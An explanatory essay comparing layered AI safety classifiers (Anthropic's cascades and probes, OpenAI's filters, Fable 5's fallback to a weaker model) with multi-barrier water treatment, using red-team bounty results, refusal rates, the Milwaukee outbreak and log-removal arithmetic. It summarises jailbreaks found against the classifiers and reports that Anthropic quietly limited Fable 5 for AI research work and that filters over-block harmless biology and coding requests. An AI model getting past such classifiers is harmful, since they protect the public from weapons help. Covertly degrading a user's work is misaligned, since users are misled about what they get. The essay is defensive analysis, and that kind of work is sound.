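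The first tier of OpenAI's cascade for biology, as Anthropic notes, checks whether a conversation is about biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted jailbreaks. A harmful biology question worded to look harmless should be less likely to get past a topic filter, but the filter also has to escalate every harmless biology question, including students' homework on cell division.

### What the new system let through and what it blocked

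To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack them. Participants received access to a protected model and eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded the answers against a list of details that an unprotected model had supplied. An answer succeeded if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score, and an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Because some campaigns received far more attempts than others, Anthropic divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries.

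| Design | Cost, older design = 100 | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

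The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the two older classifiers in series. The number of stages mattered less here than how much of the conversation each stage processed. Moving to a cascade then did not raise the rate, although by simple arithmetic a cascade should leak more than its second filter alone. The loose first threshold probably explains part of this. Anthropic also switched to newer classifier models at the same time, and their improvement could have hidden some additional leakage.

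The campaigns also differed in other ways. The older design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Opus 4 and the last protected Sonnet 4.5. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with marking schemes, which should have made attacks easier to develop. The last campaign produced one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, but a discovery rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain.

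No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak against the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss universal jailbreaks that exist. The red-teamers' results are for the cascade without a probe, so they don't show that the final system has the same weakness.

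To measure false alarms, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score conversations without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe sent about one exchange in eighteen to the second stage, or about 110 for each one the system would have refused. If the probe had blocked those exchanges itself, the system would have refused them all.

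The like-for-like drop in refusals is probably smaller than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers, which came from the small, inconclusive sample described earlier. Anthropic's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, as the table shows. Measured against that rate, refusals fell by about a third, and the probe-based system refuses slightly more than the cascade it replaced.

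The saving in computation is clearer. The original classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, and 3.5% of that overhead is 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure of about 1%. An overhead this small makes it practical for a developer to screen all traffic, including traffic that is almost never harmful.

### Storm water around the biological stage

Sewage plants sometimes let water skip a stage too. In older districts the same pipes carry sewage and rain, and a storm can bring more water than the biological tanks can hold. Forcing it all through could wash out the microbes and disable the biological stage for weeks. Some operators therefore send part of the flow around that stage and either mix it back in afterwards, called blending, or discharge it directly, according to EPA's *Peak Flows at Sewage Treatment Plants*.

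At Seattle's West Point plant, the biological stage can take up to 300 million gallons a day, while the whole plant can take 440 million in a peak storm (King County). At full flow, nearly a third of the water has to bypass the biological stage.

A federal rule prohibits intentionally diverting wastewater around any part of a plant except for essential maintenance. A Wisconsin rule allows blending only when the flow exceeds the capacity of the biological stage and diversion is necessary to avoid severe damage to the plant.

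EPA's *Summary of Wet Weather Wastewater Treatment Performance Data* (2016) gives the effect on oxygen demand at four plants:

| Plant | Flow diverted | Removal in dry weather | Removal while diverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Bay, California | 29% | 97% | 49% |
| New York, plant 1 | 22% | 92% | 77% |
| New York, plant 2 | 29% | 88% | 81% |
| New York, plant 3, partly under construction | 11% | 93% | 45% |

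Rain dilutes sewage, which can lower a plant's removal percentage even when the water it discharges is no dirtier. At East Bay, however, the oxygen demand of the discharged water rose from 6.4 mg per litre in dry weather to 42 mg while the plant was diverting flow. The diverted water left primary treatment with 98 mg per litre and made up 29% of the flow, so it contributed about 28 of the 42 mg, or two thirds.

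Storms can also make the other stages less effective, so a fair test compares rain with diversion to rain without it. East Bay's effluent contained 9 cysts of the intestinal parasite *Giardia* per litre in dry weather, 86 in rain without diversion and 550 in rain with it. EPA (2015) cites an estimate that the infection risk for people using the water for recreation at one outfall was about ten times higher with blended effluent than with effluent from full secondary treatment. Disinfection doesn't fully compensate, partly because it has less time to work. At one New York plant, average contact time with chlorine fell from 29 minutes to 15.

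In both a storm bypass and a cascade, most of what gets through may be material that missed the stronger stage. But a plant diverts water by volume, regardless of how dirty it is, while a cascade is meant to send the dangerous items to the stronger stage. How much harm Anthropic's second classifier can catch therefore depends on how well the probe selects exchanges for it. If the system sent it a random 5.5% of exchanges, the classifier could catch at most 5.5% of the harm.

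The bypass is also temporary, whereas the cascade continuously lets about 94.5% of exchanges skip the second stage. An AI system that switched off its classifiers at busy times would be a closer match. Faulty software can have the same effect unintentionally. Anthropic found during development that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could create effective jailbreaks, so testing the classifiers alone is not enough.

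### A weaker model as another outfall

The Blue Plains plant in Washington discharges into the Potomac River through two pipes, called outfalls. Outfall 002 carries water that has been through full treatment, including biological treatment, nitrogen removal and filtration. During storms, Outfall 001 carries the excess flow after only enhanced settling, disinfection and removal of the leftover chlorine (EPA, *Fact Sheet NPDES Permit Reissuance*, 2018). A flow diagram from the plant's operator, DC Water (2025), lists a limit of 225 million gallons a day for Outfall 001.

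Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a second route for some requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It did the same with suspected distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing one. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal, and reported that more than 95% of sessions in early data involved no switch to Opus.

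Both systems use a second route when the main one is closed. At Blue Plains, the second route is worse for the river, and the operator uses it to avoid overloading the plant. In Fable 5, the second route is supposed to be safer for the public and worse only for the user. California's rule for plants that turn wastewater into drinking water is a closer match. It requires the control system to divert the water or shut off the flow when treatment falls short of the required log reductions (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 22 § 64669.85*). This diversion responds to a measurement of treatment and protects the people downstream, but water that fails the test goes to no customer, while Fable's user still receives an answer.

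A user also needs to know which route the answer took. Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback, but it had also limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research without telling them. It withdrew the covert part of that policy within a day or so, after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Users can easily miss even a disclosed switch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to avoid attributing Opus's work to it.

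### The price of a false alarm

Treating water that is already clean wastes electricity and chemicals, and may create by-products such as the NDMA described earlier, but the customer still gets water. Some advanced processes discard part of the flow as brine, though the operator can see how much. When a filter wrongly refuses an AI answer, the user loses that answer entirely. A water engineer can therefore add a stage as a precaution mainly by spending more money, while an AI developer who adds a blocking filter also removes some harmless answers. If ten independent filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless items, and any single flag blocks an item, together they refuse 9.6% of harmless items.

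Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them reduces how much users lose from each false alarm. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much to the user as the stronger model's, a diversion loses the user a fifth as much as a refusal would. The developer could then use a broader classifier that raises up to five times as many false alarms without increasing users' total loss. The 80% figure is invented, and for some professional tasks a weaker answer may be worth nothing.

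Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. The margin can absorb a partial failure, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only material that was unlikely to be dangerous.

Anthropic trained a new classifier in June after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's tests had found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, so the change may have hindered ordinary programmers more than attackers.

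The August update moved the boundary the other way, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked internal and external experts to comment. By then, flagged biology questions went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends, but gave no miss rate. The 85% figure therefore measures how much less often users trigger the filter, but doesn't measure how much more harmful material might get past it.

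An average also hides how unevenly a filter affects users. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback at launch, yet almost every biology question triggered one, so a biology teacher would have met the filter all day while a novelist might never have noticed it. Customers on the same water main share the cost of extra treatment much more evenly. Later versions have narrowed the gap only partly. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

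One way to reduce false alarms is to adjust the filters that particular users' requests pass through. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, security teams and life-science researchers whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards. This doesn't loosen the filters for everyone else, but the check on applicants becomes another filter, with its own miss rate and false-positive rate.

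## How water engineers add up the removal of several stages

Some communities purify sewage until it is fit to drink. In direct potable reuse, the purified water enters a drinking water system, or the supply just upstream of a drinking water plant, without first spending months in a reservoir or aquifer. A regulator can't approve this water by testing samples, because the safe concentrations of pathogens are far below what laboratories can detect, according to the California State Water Board's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024). Instead, engineers calculate how many logs of removal the sewage needs and add up the logs that tests have demonstrated at each stage. California's rules for this took effect on 1 October 2024, according to the State Water Board's *Direct Potable Reuse Regulations*.

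### From a tolerated risk to a number of logs

The calculation starts from the risk of infection that the regulator will accept. California accepts one infection per 10,000 people a year, a figure it took from existing rules for drinking water from rivers and lakes. The California State Water Board describes this limit as a policy decision. Spread evenly over the year, the accepted risk is 0.00000027 per person per day. The board then worked out a separate target for viruses and for each of two intestinal parasites that spread through water, *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium*.

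*Giardia* has the simplest calculation. If a person swallows d cysts, the chance of infection is:

P = 1 − e^(−0.0199 × d)

For very small doses this is almost exactly 0.0199 × d, so one cyst has about a one in fifty chance of causing an infection. The board assumes that people drink 2 litres of water a day:

Tolerated dose: 0.00000027 ÷ 0.0199 = 0.0000136 cysts a day

Tolerated concentration: 0.0000136 ÷ 2 = 0.0000068 cysts per litre

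Highest concentration expected in sewage: 100,000 cysts per litre

Reduction needed: log₁₀ (100,000 ÷ 0.0000068) = 10.2

At the tolerated concentration, a person would swallow one cyst about every 200 years.

The board rounded the 10.2 down to 10. If sewage always contained 100,000 cysts per litre and treatment removed exactly 10 logs, the annual risk would be about 1.5 in 10,000, slightly above the goal. But most sewage contains fewer cysts. The board rounded up for the other two pathogens. It set no target for bacteria, because treatment that removes enough of these hardier organisms will easily remove enough bacteria too.

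### Credits, a reserve and a cap

A plant can claim log credits for a stage only after a validation study. Researchers must challenge the stage with a pathogen, or a stand-in for one, that resists that kind of treatment, and use enough of it to measure the reduction they claim. A stage that removes 6 logs leaves one organism in a million, so a test with 1,000 organisms couldn't demonstrate that removal. They must also find a measurement that tracks the removal and that operators can take continuously. Engineers then add the credits for all the stages to get the treatment train's total for each pathogen.

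The board also requires a reserve, in case a stage fails briefly without anyone noticing. To size this reserve, the board modelled a power cut at an advanced oxidation stage, which uses ultraviolet light and an oxidant to inactivate pathogens. The board assumed that this stage, which can count for 6 logs, fails completely for 15 minutes once a year. During that time, a million times as many pathogens get through. Since 15 minutes is 1/96 of a day, the day's total rises by a factor of about 1,000,000 ÷ 96, or roughly 10,000, which is 4 logs.

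| | Viruses | *Giardia* | *Cryptosporidium* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest concentration in sewage, per litre | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Tolerated in drinking water, per litre | 0.00000033 | 0.0000068 | 0.00000014 |
| Calculated reduction, logs | 15.5 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| Minimum at all times, logs | 16 | 10 | 11 |
| Reserve, logs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total the plant must be built for, logs | 20 | 14 | 15 |

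The size of the reserve depends on the decision to limit risk every day. For the same failure, a reserve of about 2 logs would meet the annual goal, according to Sylvestre, Reynaert and Julian (2023) in *Defining Risk-Based Monitoring Frequencies to Verify the Performance of Water Treatment Barriers*.

A plant must achieve the full total at least 90% of the time in each month, and must stop delivering water if removal of any of the three pathogens falls below the minimum. EPA's *Summary of California's Water Reuse Guideline or Regulation* also lists a requirement for at least four separate processes that are each credited with 1 log or more, and a limit of 6 logs for any one process, however well it performs in tests. The treatment train must also use three different mechanisms: a membrane that strains pathogens out, a chemical that inactivates them, and ultraviolet light. The board reasons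 that a change in the water that impairs one barrier may not affect a different kind of barrier.

For viruses, the cap alone would require four processes, since three could count for only 18 of the 20 logs. For the two parasites, three processes at 6 logs each would be enough, so the four-process rule adds a fourth. The board lets a plant replace no more than 2 logs of treatment by mixing purified water with water from another source, because mixing dilutes pathogens without destroying any.

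### The dispute over California's targets

Pecson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *Science-based pathogen treatment requirements for direct potable reuse*, started from the same tolerated risk and the same 2 litres a day, but arrived at minimum targets of 13 logs for viruses and 10 each for *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium*. They agree with the 4-log reserve, which brings their totals to 17/14/14, compared with California's 20/14/15. California therefore requires a thousand times more virus removal.

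The two sides disagree mainly about the concentration of pathogens in the sewage. The board took the highest concentration it could find in the literature and assumed that sewage always contains that much. Pecson and colleagues used the whole range of concentrations from older data and a 14-month programme that took 120 samples at five plants serving a quarter of California's population. They simulated 10,000 days of varying sewage, found the reduction that would be enough on 99.99% of them, and rounded it up.

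For *Cryptosporidium*, the newer data are clearly better. The board's figure of 10,000 oocysts per litre (an oocyst is the form in which the parasite spreads) rests partly on a Norwegian study of 34 samples. Each sample was 50 microlitres, about one drop, so the lowest concentration it could detect was 20,000 per litre, from a single oocyst. The Californian programme examined a litre at a time and found oocysts in 98% of samples, and the combined data have a median of about 80 per litre. With these data the target drops from 11 logs to 9.5, or 10 after rounding.

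The target for viruses is harder to set. The board based it on norovirus, using a maximum of a billion gene copies per litre. The laboratory method behind that number also detects genetic material from viruses that can no longer infect anyone, but the board counted every copy as an infectious virus. For enteroviruses, laboratories can measure both gene copies and infectious viruses, and the Californian samples contained 1 to 10,000 gene copies per infectious enterovirus. Norovirus's infectivity and typical concentration are also uncertain. Pecson and colleagues calculate that the norovirus target could be anything from 6 to 16 logs, depending on the assumptions.

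They therefore used other viruses, combining measured concentrations of live enteroviruses with the high infectivity of rotavirus. They also assumed that laboratory cultures detect only a tenth of the infectious viruses present. This gave 12.8 logs, which they rounded up to 13. The method is cautious in its own way, but the extra factor of ten is a judgement rather than a measurement.

The board suspected that the new samples understated norovirus, because masks, distancing and school closures had suppressed outbreaks in 2020. The state's expert panel disagreed with the board's decision not to rely on the new data, but found that the rules would protect public health. Several utilities argued that the rules required excessive treatment. One of them, the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, had helped fund Pecson and colleagues' work, as had the board.

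Other states require less. EPA gives Arizona's standard targets as 13/10/10, and the state's rule took effect on 4 March 2025, according to a press release from its environmental agency, ADEQ (*Advanced Water Purification (AWP) Approved*, 2025). Colorado uses 12/10/10 for direct reuse, according to Clements, van der Nagel and colleagues in *Review of quantitative microbial risk assessments for potable water reuse* (2025). They describe one analysis in which 12/10/10 never met the goal of one infection per 10,000 people a year, and another in which 5 to 10 logs were enough for the two parasites at 20 plants. The second analysis assumed much lower concentrations of parasites in the incoming water. Engineers who agree on how to add up removal can still disagree by several logs about how much a plant needs.

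### Testing the sum without its best stage

A large total can depend heavily on one stage. The National Research Council's *Issues in Potable Reuse* (1998) recommends leaving the most effective stage out of the sum and checking whether the others still meet the requirement. It demonstrates this on two hypothetical treatment trains and four hypothetical pathogens, A to D, with a safety factor included in the requirements. After secondary treatment, the water contains 10,000,000 organisms of pathogen A per unit of volume. The safe level is 1, and the safety factor of 100 lowers the goal to 0.01, so the train must remove 9 logs.

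The first train relies on chemicals, carbon and light:

| Logs removed | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lime | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtration | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Activated carbon | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Advanced oxidation | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ultraviolet light | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Chlorine | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total | 16.0 | 17.3 | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| Total without advanced oxidation | 11.0 | 11.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
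| Required | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

This train exceeds the required removal of A and B by at least 2 logs, even after losing its best stage. It falls short of the requirement for C and D even with every stage working, but an engineer who tested it only with A and B would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The other train replaces lime, filtration and carbon with two membrane processes, microfiltration and reverse osmosis, each of which removes 5 logs of C and D. Its totals are 22, 18.5, 17 and 12.5 logs, all above the requirement. Without its best stage, it still removes enough of A, B and C, but only 7.5 logs of D, which is 1.5 too few. This weakness is not visible in the full total for D, which exceeds the requirement by 3.5 logs.

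A plant that barely meets California's rule could fail the same test. If one stage is credited with the maximum 6 logs for all three pathogens, losing it leaves 14 logs for viruses, 8 for *Giardia* and 9 for *Cryptosporidium*, each 2 below the minimum. The reserve covers a lapse of 15 minutes. If the lapse lasts longer, California relies on the plant to shut off the water. Simulations by Pecson and colleagues suggest that the danger is smaller than this sum implies, at least for *Cryptosporidium*. They modelled a plant with 14 logs that lost 6 of them for a full day, on 1% of days in the year. The plant still met the annual goal more than 99% of the time, because sewage seldom contains as many oocysts as the targets assume.

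### Why averaging logs hides failures

Suppose that a stage removes 6 logs of a pathogen for 99% of the time and only 2 logs for the other 1%. Averaging the logs makes the failures look trivial, but averaging the share of pathogens that gets through does not:

Average of the logs: (0.99 × 6) + (0.01 × 2) = 5.96

Average share getting through: (0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.000101

Reduction actually achieved: log₁₀ (1 ÷ 0.000101) = 4.0

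About 92 times as many pathogens get through as would at a constant 5.96 logs, and 99% of them get through during the 1% of the time when the stage is performing badly. Averaging logs overstates the true reduction whenever performance varies. In the power cut that California modelled, the stage loses 6 logs for 15 minutes, or 1/96 of a day, which lowers the day's average by only 0.06 logs. A designer who averaged logs would have concluded that the plant needed almost no reserve.

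Petterson, Hijnen and Smeets (2020), in *Comment on: Describing water treatment process performance*, call this common knowledge. They accept the corrected calculation for one process over time, or for several units running side by side, but object to applying it to figures from separate studies. Those studies used equipment of different sizes under different conditions, so the spread in their results doesn't show how one plant's performance varies over time. Averages of logs are still used. *Systematic Review of Microorganism Removal Performance by Physiochemical Water Treatment Technologies* reports one for each technology, though it suggests the 25th percentile as a conservative value for poorly maintained systems.

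Brief failures also limit how much credit a stage should get. Sylvestre and colleagues calculate that a stage that fails abruptly can deliver 6 logs over a year only if its failures total no more than about 10 seconds. Some sensors take longer than that to register a change in the water. A credit of 4 logs, the maximum in some jurisdictions, allows about 15 minutes of failure a year. Chemical disinfection can tolerate longer interruptions, because the disinfectant already in the tank keeps working for a while after the dosing pump stops. California's 6-log cap therefore looks high for a stage that can fail all at once, which makes the reserve more important.

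### What a ledger for AI filters would need

An AI developer could do a similar calculation, starting with the rate of harm it would tolerate and an estimate of how many harmful requests it receives. Suppose a service receives 1,000 serious requests a year for help with a biological weapon, and its developer would accept one success per decade. The filters would have to reduce the decade's 10,000 requests to one, which is 4 logs. The protected model in Anthropic's 2025 test achieved 1.36 logs, though against unusually difficult prompts.

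Both numbers in this example are invented, and a developer would struggle to replace them with real ones. It can't count the harmful requests that its filters miss, and nobody has measured how often a dangerous answer leads to harm, whereas researchers have estimated how often a *Giardia* cyst leads to infection. Anthropic and OpenAI publish miss rates, refusal rates and counts of vulnerabilities, but they don't publish a tolerated rate of harm to compare these figures with.

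The 1998 table is a good reason to count removal separately for each class of harm. OpenAI does part of this by publishing separate results for biology and cybersecurity. Converted to logs, the results for Astra's trained refusals are 2.7 on severe biology prompts and 1.1 on cybersecurity jailbreaks. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since only the cybersecurity set consisted of jailbreaks. Anthropic's red-teaming campaigns produced one combined count for all types of weapon, so a weakness confined to one type could go unnoticed.

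To compare accounts, developers would need reference test items that serve the same purpose as the resistant pathogen in a validation study. Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own prompts, and Anthropic's changed between campaigns, so one log in one company's results may represent much more protection than one log in another's. A shared set would solve this, but developers could train their filters on it, even by accident, a risk that doesn't arise when testing chlorine on an organism. An outside body would have to keep the items secret and replace them regularly.

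The test set would also have to be large. If a filter stops all of n test items, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Demonstrating 3 logs would therefore take about 3,000 harmful items without a miss, and 6 logs would take about three million. Anthropic's 10,000 jailbreak prompts could have supported a credit of at most 3.5 logs, even if the classifiers had stopped every one. The limit would be lower if many of the prompts were variations on the same few jailbreaks.

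This limit would be a sensible basis for capping the credit given to any one filter. The cap should also reflect how reliably the filter runs. If a software fault lets everything through 1% of the time, and harmful requests arrive evenly, the filter can't remove more than 2 logs, however well it performs in tests. Neither company's published results include such a cap.

Developers have come closest to testing a system with its best filter removed. In its 2025 comparison, Anthropic found that the classifiers supplied nearly all the protection against its jailbreak prompts, but it removed the input and output classifiers together. For the 2026 system, Anthropic also tested the probe alone, which achieved 1.9 logs against recorded attacks. The outside red-teamers attacked complete systems, so their counts don't separate one filter's contribution from another's.

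A full test would run the same attacks several times, leaving out a different filter each time, and report the results for each class of harm. In a cascade, removing the first filter would also leave the second with nothing to check, unless the developer sent all the traffic to the second.

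## Why stages that look different fail together

Leaving one stage out of the sum shows the effect of that stage failing alone. But one fault can stop several stages at once, and some pollutants are hard for every stage to remove. In both cases, a microbe that gets past one stage has a better than average chance of getting past the next, so adding the stages' log removals overstates the protection. When one event or weakness disables several stages together, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure.

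### One fault, several stages

Suppose three stages each remove 3 logs, and each stops working for one hour a year and lets everything through. If the three outages come at unrelated times, the plant removes 8.9 logs over the year. If a single power cut causes all three, the whole flow goes untreated for one of the year's 8,760 hours, and the plant removes only 3.9 logs. A fourth stage on the same power supply would not improve that figure.

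A storm can also weaken several stages at once by overloading the biological stage and shortening the time chlorine has to work, as happened at one of the New York plants.

A failed step upstream can be harder to notice because the equipment downstream may be running normally. The National Research Council gives the example of settling and filtration, which take place in separate tanks. If both depend on a chemical added earlier to make particles clump together, engineers shouldn't count them as independent barriers. By this reasoning, an engineer who tests a plant by leaving out its best stage should leave out settling and filtration together.

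### The Milwaukee outbreak

In 1993 Milwaukee took its drinking water from Lake Michigan through a northern and a southern treatment plant. Each added chlorine and a coagulant, a chemical that makes particles clump. The clumps settled in a tank, and sand filters caught much of what remained. Oocysts of the parasite *Cryptosporidium* are only 3 to 6 micrometres across and highly resistant to chlorine (Marsh, 2023, *Public Water Supply Contamination*). Despite these three stages, nearly all the protection against the parasite depended on the right dose of coagulant.

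In September 1992 both plants had replaced their usual coagulant, alum, with polyaluminium chloride, because alum made the water more likely to dissolve lead and copper from old pipes. The following spring, a deep snowpack melted quickly, and rainfall between 21 March and 20 April beat the 1929 record by 30%. Sewers overflowed, and sewage that the city had disinfected but not fully treated ran into the harbour. Unusual north-easterly winds probably helped push it towards the southern plant's intake. *Lessons from Waterborne Disease Outbreaks* (Institute of Medicine, 2009) gives this account.

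The southern plant's staff had little experience of adjusting the new coagulant. An instrument that could have helped them set the dose was out of use because it had been installed incorrectly, and the monitors for continuously measuring turbidity (cloudiness) were not running, according to Haycock's *How the outbreak of disease changed the way we engineer water* (2025). In the ten years to January 1993, the turbidity of the plant's treated water had never exceeded 0.4 units. On 28 and 30 March it reached 1.7, even though staff had adjusted the dose. They went back to alum on 2 April, but turbidity reached 1.5 three days later.

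The water still met every state and federal standard. Staff measured turbidity every eight hours, as often as the rules required, and tests found no coliforms, the bacteria used as a sign of faecal contamination. Chlorine kills coliforms much more easily than the parasite's oocysts, so this test gave no warning that the oocysts were getting through.

The plant also recycled the water it used to wash its filters, which returned some of what the filters had caught to the incoming water. Infected residents excreted billions of oocysts into the sewers, and some of those sewers were overflowing into the lake.

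On 5 April the city's health department received reports of widespread absence from schools and workplaces. By 7 April laboratories had found *Cryptosporidium* in eight adults, and that evening the mayor told residents to boil their water. Investigators then compared nursing homes, whose residents seldom drink water from elsewhere. Diarrhoea rose sharply in homes that used water from the southern plant, but not in those supplied by the northern plant or in a southern home with its own well. The northern plant had changed to the same coagulant without a similar rise in turbidity, so the new chemical alone can't explain the outbreak.

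*A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (Mac Kenzie and colleagues, 1994) estimated from a telephone survey that the 1993 outbreak gave 403,000 people diarrhoea. Investigators attributed 69 deaths to it, mostly among people with AIDS. *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (Corso, Kramer and colleagues, 2003) put the cost at $96.2 million.

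The number of illnesses is uncertain because the survey relied on people's memories after heavy news coverage, and critics have argued that the true figure was much lower. But infection was certainly widespread. In blood samples from children in the south of the city, the share with antibodies to the parasite rose from 7% before the outbreak to about 80% after it.

Milwaukee stopped recycling the wash water and put a turbidity monitor on every filter, with an alarm and automatic shutdown. The city spent $89 million on its plants between 1993 and 1998. It moved the southern intake 4,200 feet further out, beyond the path of contamination from the harbour, and replaced chlorine with ozone as the main disinfectant. Ozone destroys the parasite's oocysts, so the plants now had a barrier that could still work if coagulation failed.

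AI filters can depend on a shared step in the same way. If the software that extracts text from uploaded documents wrongly returns a blank page, every filter that relies on that text will approve it. Filters can also share a specification. Anthropic trained its 2025 input and output classifiers from the same list of permitted and forbidden content, so an error in the list could have affected both.

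### Putting numbers on reliability

Engineers had recommended multiple barriers for years but paid little attention to specifying how reliable a water-reuse system should be. Haas and Trussell (1998), in *Frameworks for assessing reliability of multiple, independent barriers in potable water reuse*, proposed two ways to specify this, one that formally extends the multiple-barrier idea and one based on probability. They concluded that both would require much more information about how each process fails and how often it reaches a given level of performance.

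Data on failures are hard to collect from a plant that works well. Pecson, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *Reliability of pathogen control in direct potable reuse*, followed a full-scale demonstration plant for a year and saw no critical failure that affected pathogen removal, so they simulated some. Without failures, the median risk of *Cryptosporidium* infection was about 1 in 20 billion per person per year. With one 24-hour failure in each process every year, the highest risk was about 1 in 90,000, still well within the goal of 1 in 10,000. They simulated a separate failure for each process, so the results probably understate the danger from one event that disables several.

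### Microbes that resist every stage

Stages can also fail together when nothing has broken. Suppose that one microbe in 1,000 is resistant, and that each stage removes 3 logs of the ordinary microbes but only 0.5 log of the resistant ones, so nearly a third of those survive. If a billion microbes enter a train of three such stages, the expected numbers are:

| | Ordinary microbes | Resistant microbes | Total | Logs removed by the stage |
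|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influent | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | |
| After stage 1 | 999,000 | 316,228 | 1,315,228 | 2.9 |
| After stage 2 | 999 | 100,000 | 100,999 | 1.1 |
| After stage 3 | 1 | 31,623 | 31,624 | 0.5 |

Each stage would remove about 2.9 logs if tested alone on the influent. If these removals added up, the three stages together would remove 8.6 logs and leave about two microbes, but they remove only 4.5 logs and leave more than 31,000.

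The second and third stages work as well as the first, but they receive a different mixture. Resistant microbes make up 0.1% of the influent, 24% of the water leaving the first stage and 99% of the water leaving the second. A similar pattern, which engineers call tailing, can appear within a single disinfection tank, where the number of survivors falls steeply at first and then levels off.

A microbe can be hard to remove because of where it is. The solids that shield bacteria from ultraviolet light can also protect them from chlorine, so ordinary bacteria shielded this way would resist two stages that work quite differently.

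Adding the stages' log removals gives the wrong total here because the same microbes resist every stage. If resistance to one stage were unrelated to resistance to the others, the train would remove the full 8.6 logs. This is a good reason for California to require three different mechanisms. California also requires testing with resistant organisms, which is a further safeguard. Under that testing, each of these stages would get credit for 0.5 log, or 1.5 logs in total. The other 3 of the train's 4.5 logs come only from resistant microbes being rare in the influent.

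### Items that every filter finds hard

Now suppose that each of three AI filters misses 2% of most harmful items but 82% of a difficult tenth:

Each filter misses: (0.9 × 0.02) + (0.1 × 0.82) = 0.10, or 10%

Three independent filters would miss: 0.10³ = 0.001, or 0.1%

These three miss: (0.9 × 0.02³) + (0.1 × 0.82³) = 0.055, or 5.5%

The stack lets through 55 times as much harm as it would if its filters failed independently, and almost all of that harm comes from the difficult tenth. Even ten such filters would miss 1.4%.

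When one of these filters misses an item, that is evidence that the item is difficult, so the next filter is more likely to miss it too, even though the filters don't influence each other. An item chosen at random has a 10% chance of belonging to the difficult tenth. Once one filter has missed it, that chance rises to 82%, and the chance that the next filter will miss it rises from 10% to 68%.

The general rule is that the mean of a power is at least the power of the mean. If θ is the chance that a filter misses a given item, and n filters are equally likely to miss it, then:

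mean of θⁿ ≥ (mean of θ)ⁿ

The left side is the true joint miss rate, and the right side is what that rate would be if the filters failed independently. With more than one filter, the two are equal only if every item is equally hard. For two filters, the gap is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from item to item.

Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and combining their outputs by vote. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that even versions written independently will fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

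They illustrated the point with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Both coins are always under the same condition, and nothing else links them. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

The effect can be large even when no input is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a version failed on average twice in 10,000 runs, and no input caused more than a tenth of all possible versions to fail. Getting below one failure in a billion by majority vote would have taken five versions if they failed independently, but it took seventeen because some inputs were harder than others.

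This limits the benefit of training filters separately, as OpenAI does with Astra's biology refusals and classifiers. Separate training can keep one filter's accidental errors out of another. But if some requests are inherently harder to recognise, the filters will still tend to miss the same ones.

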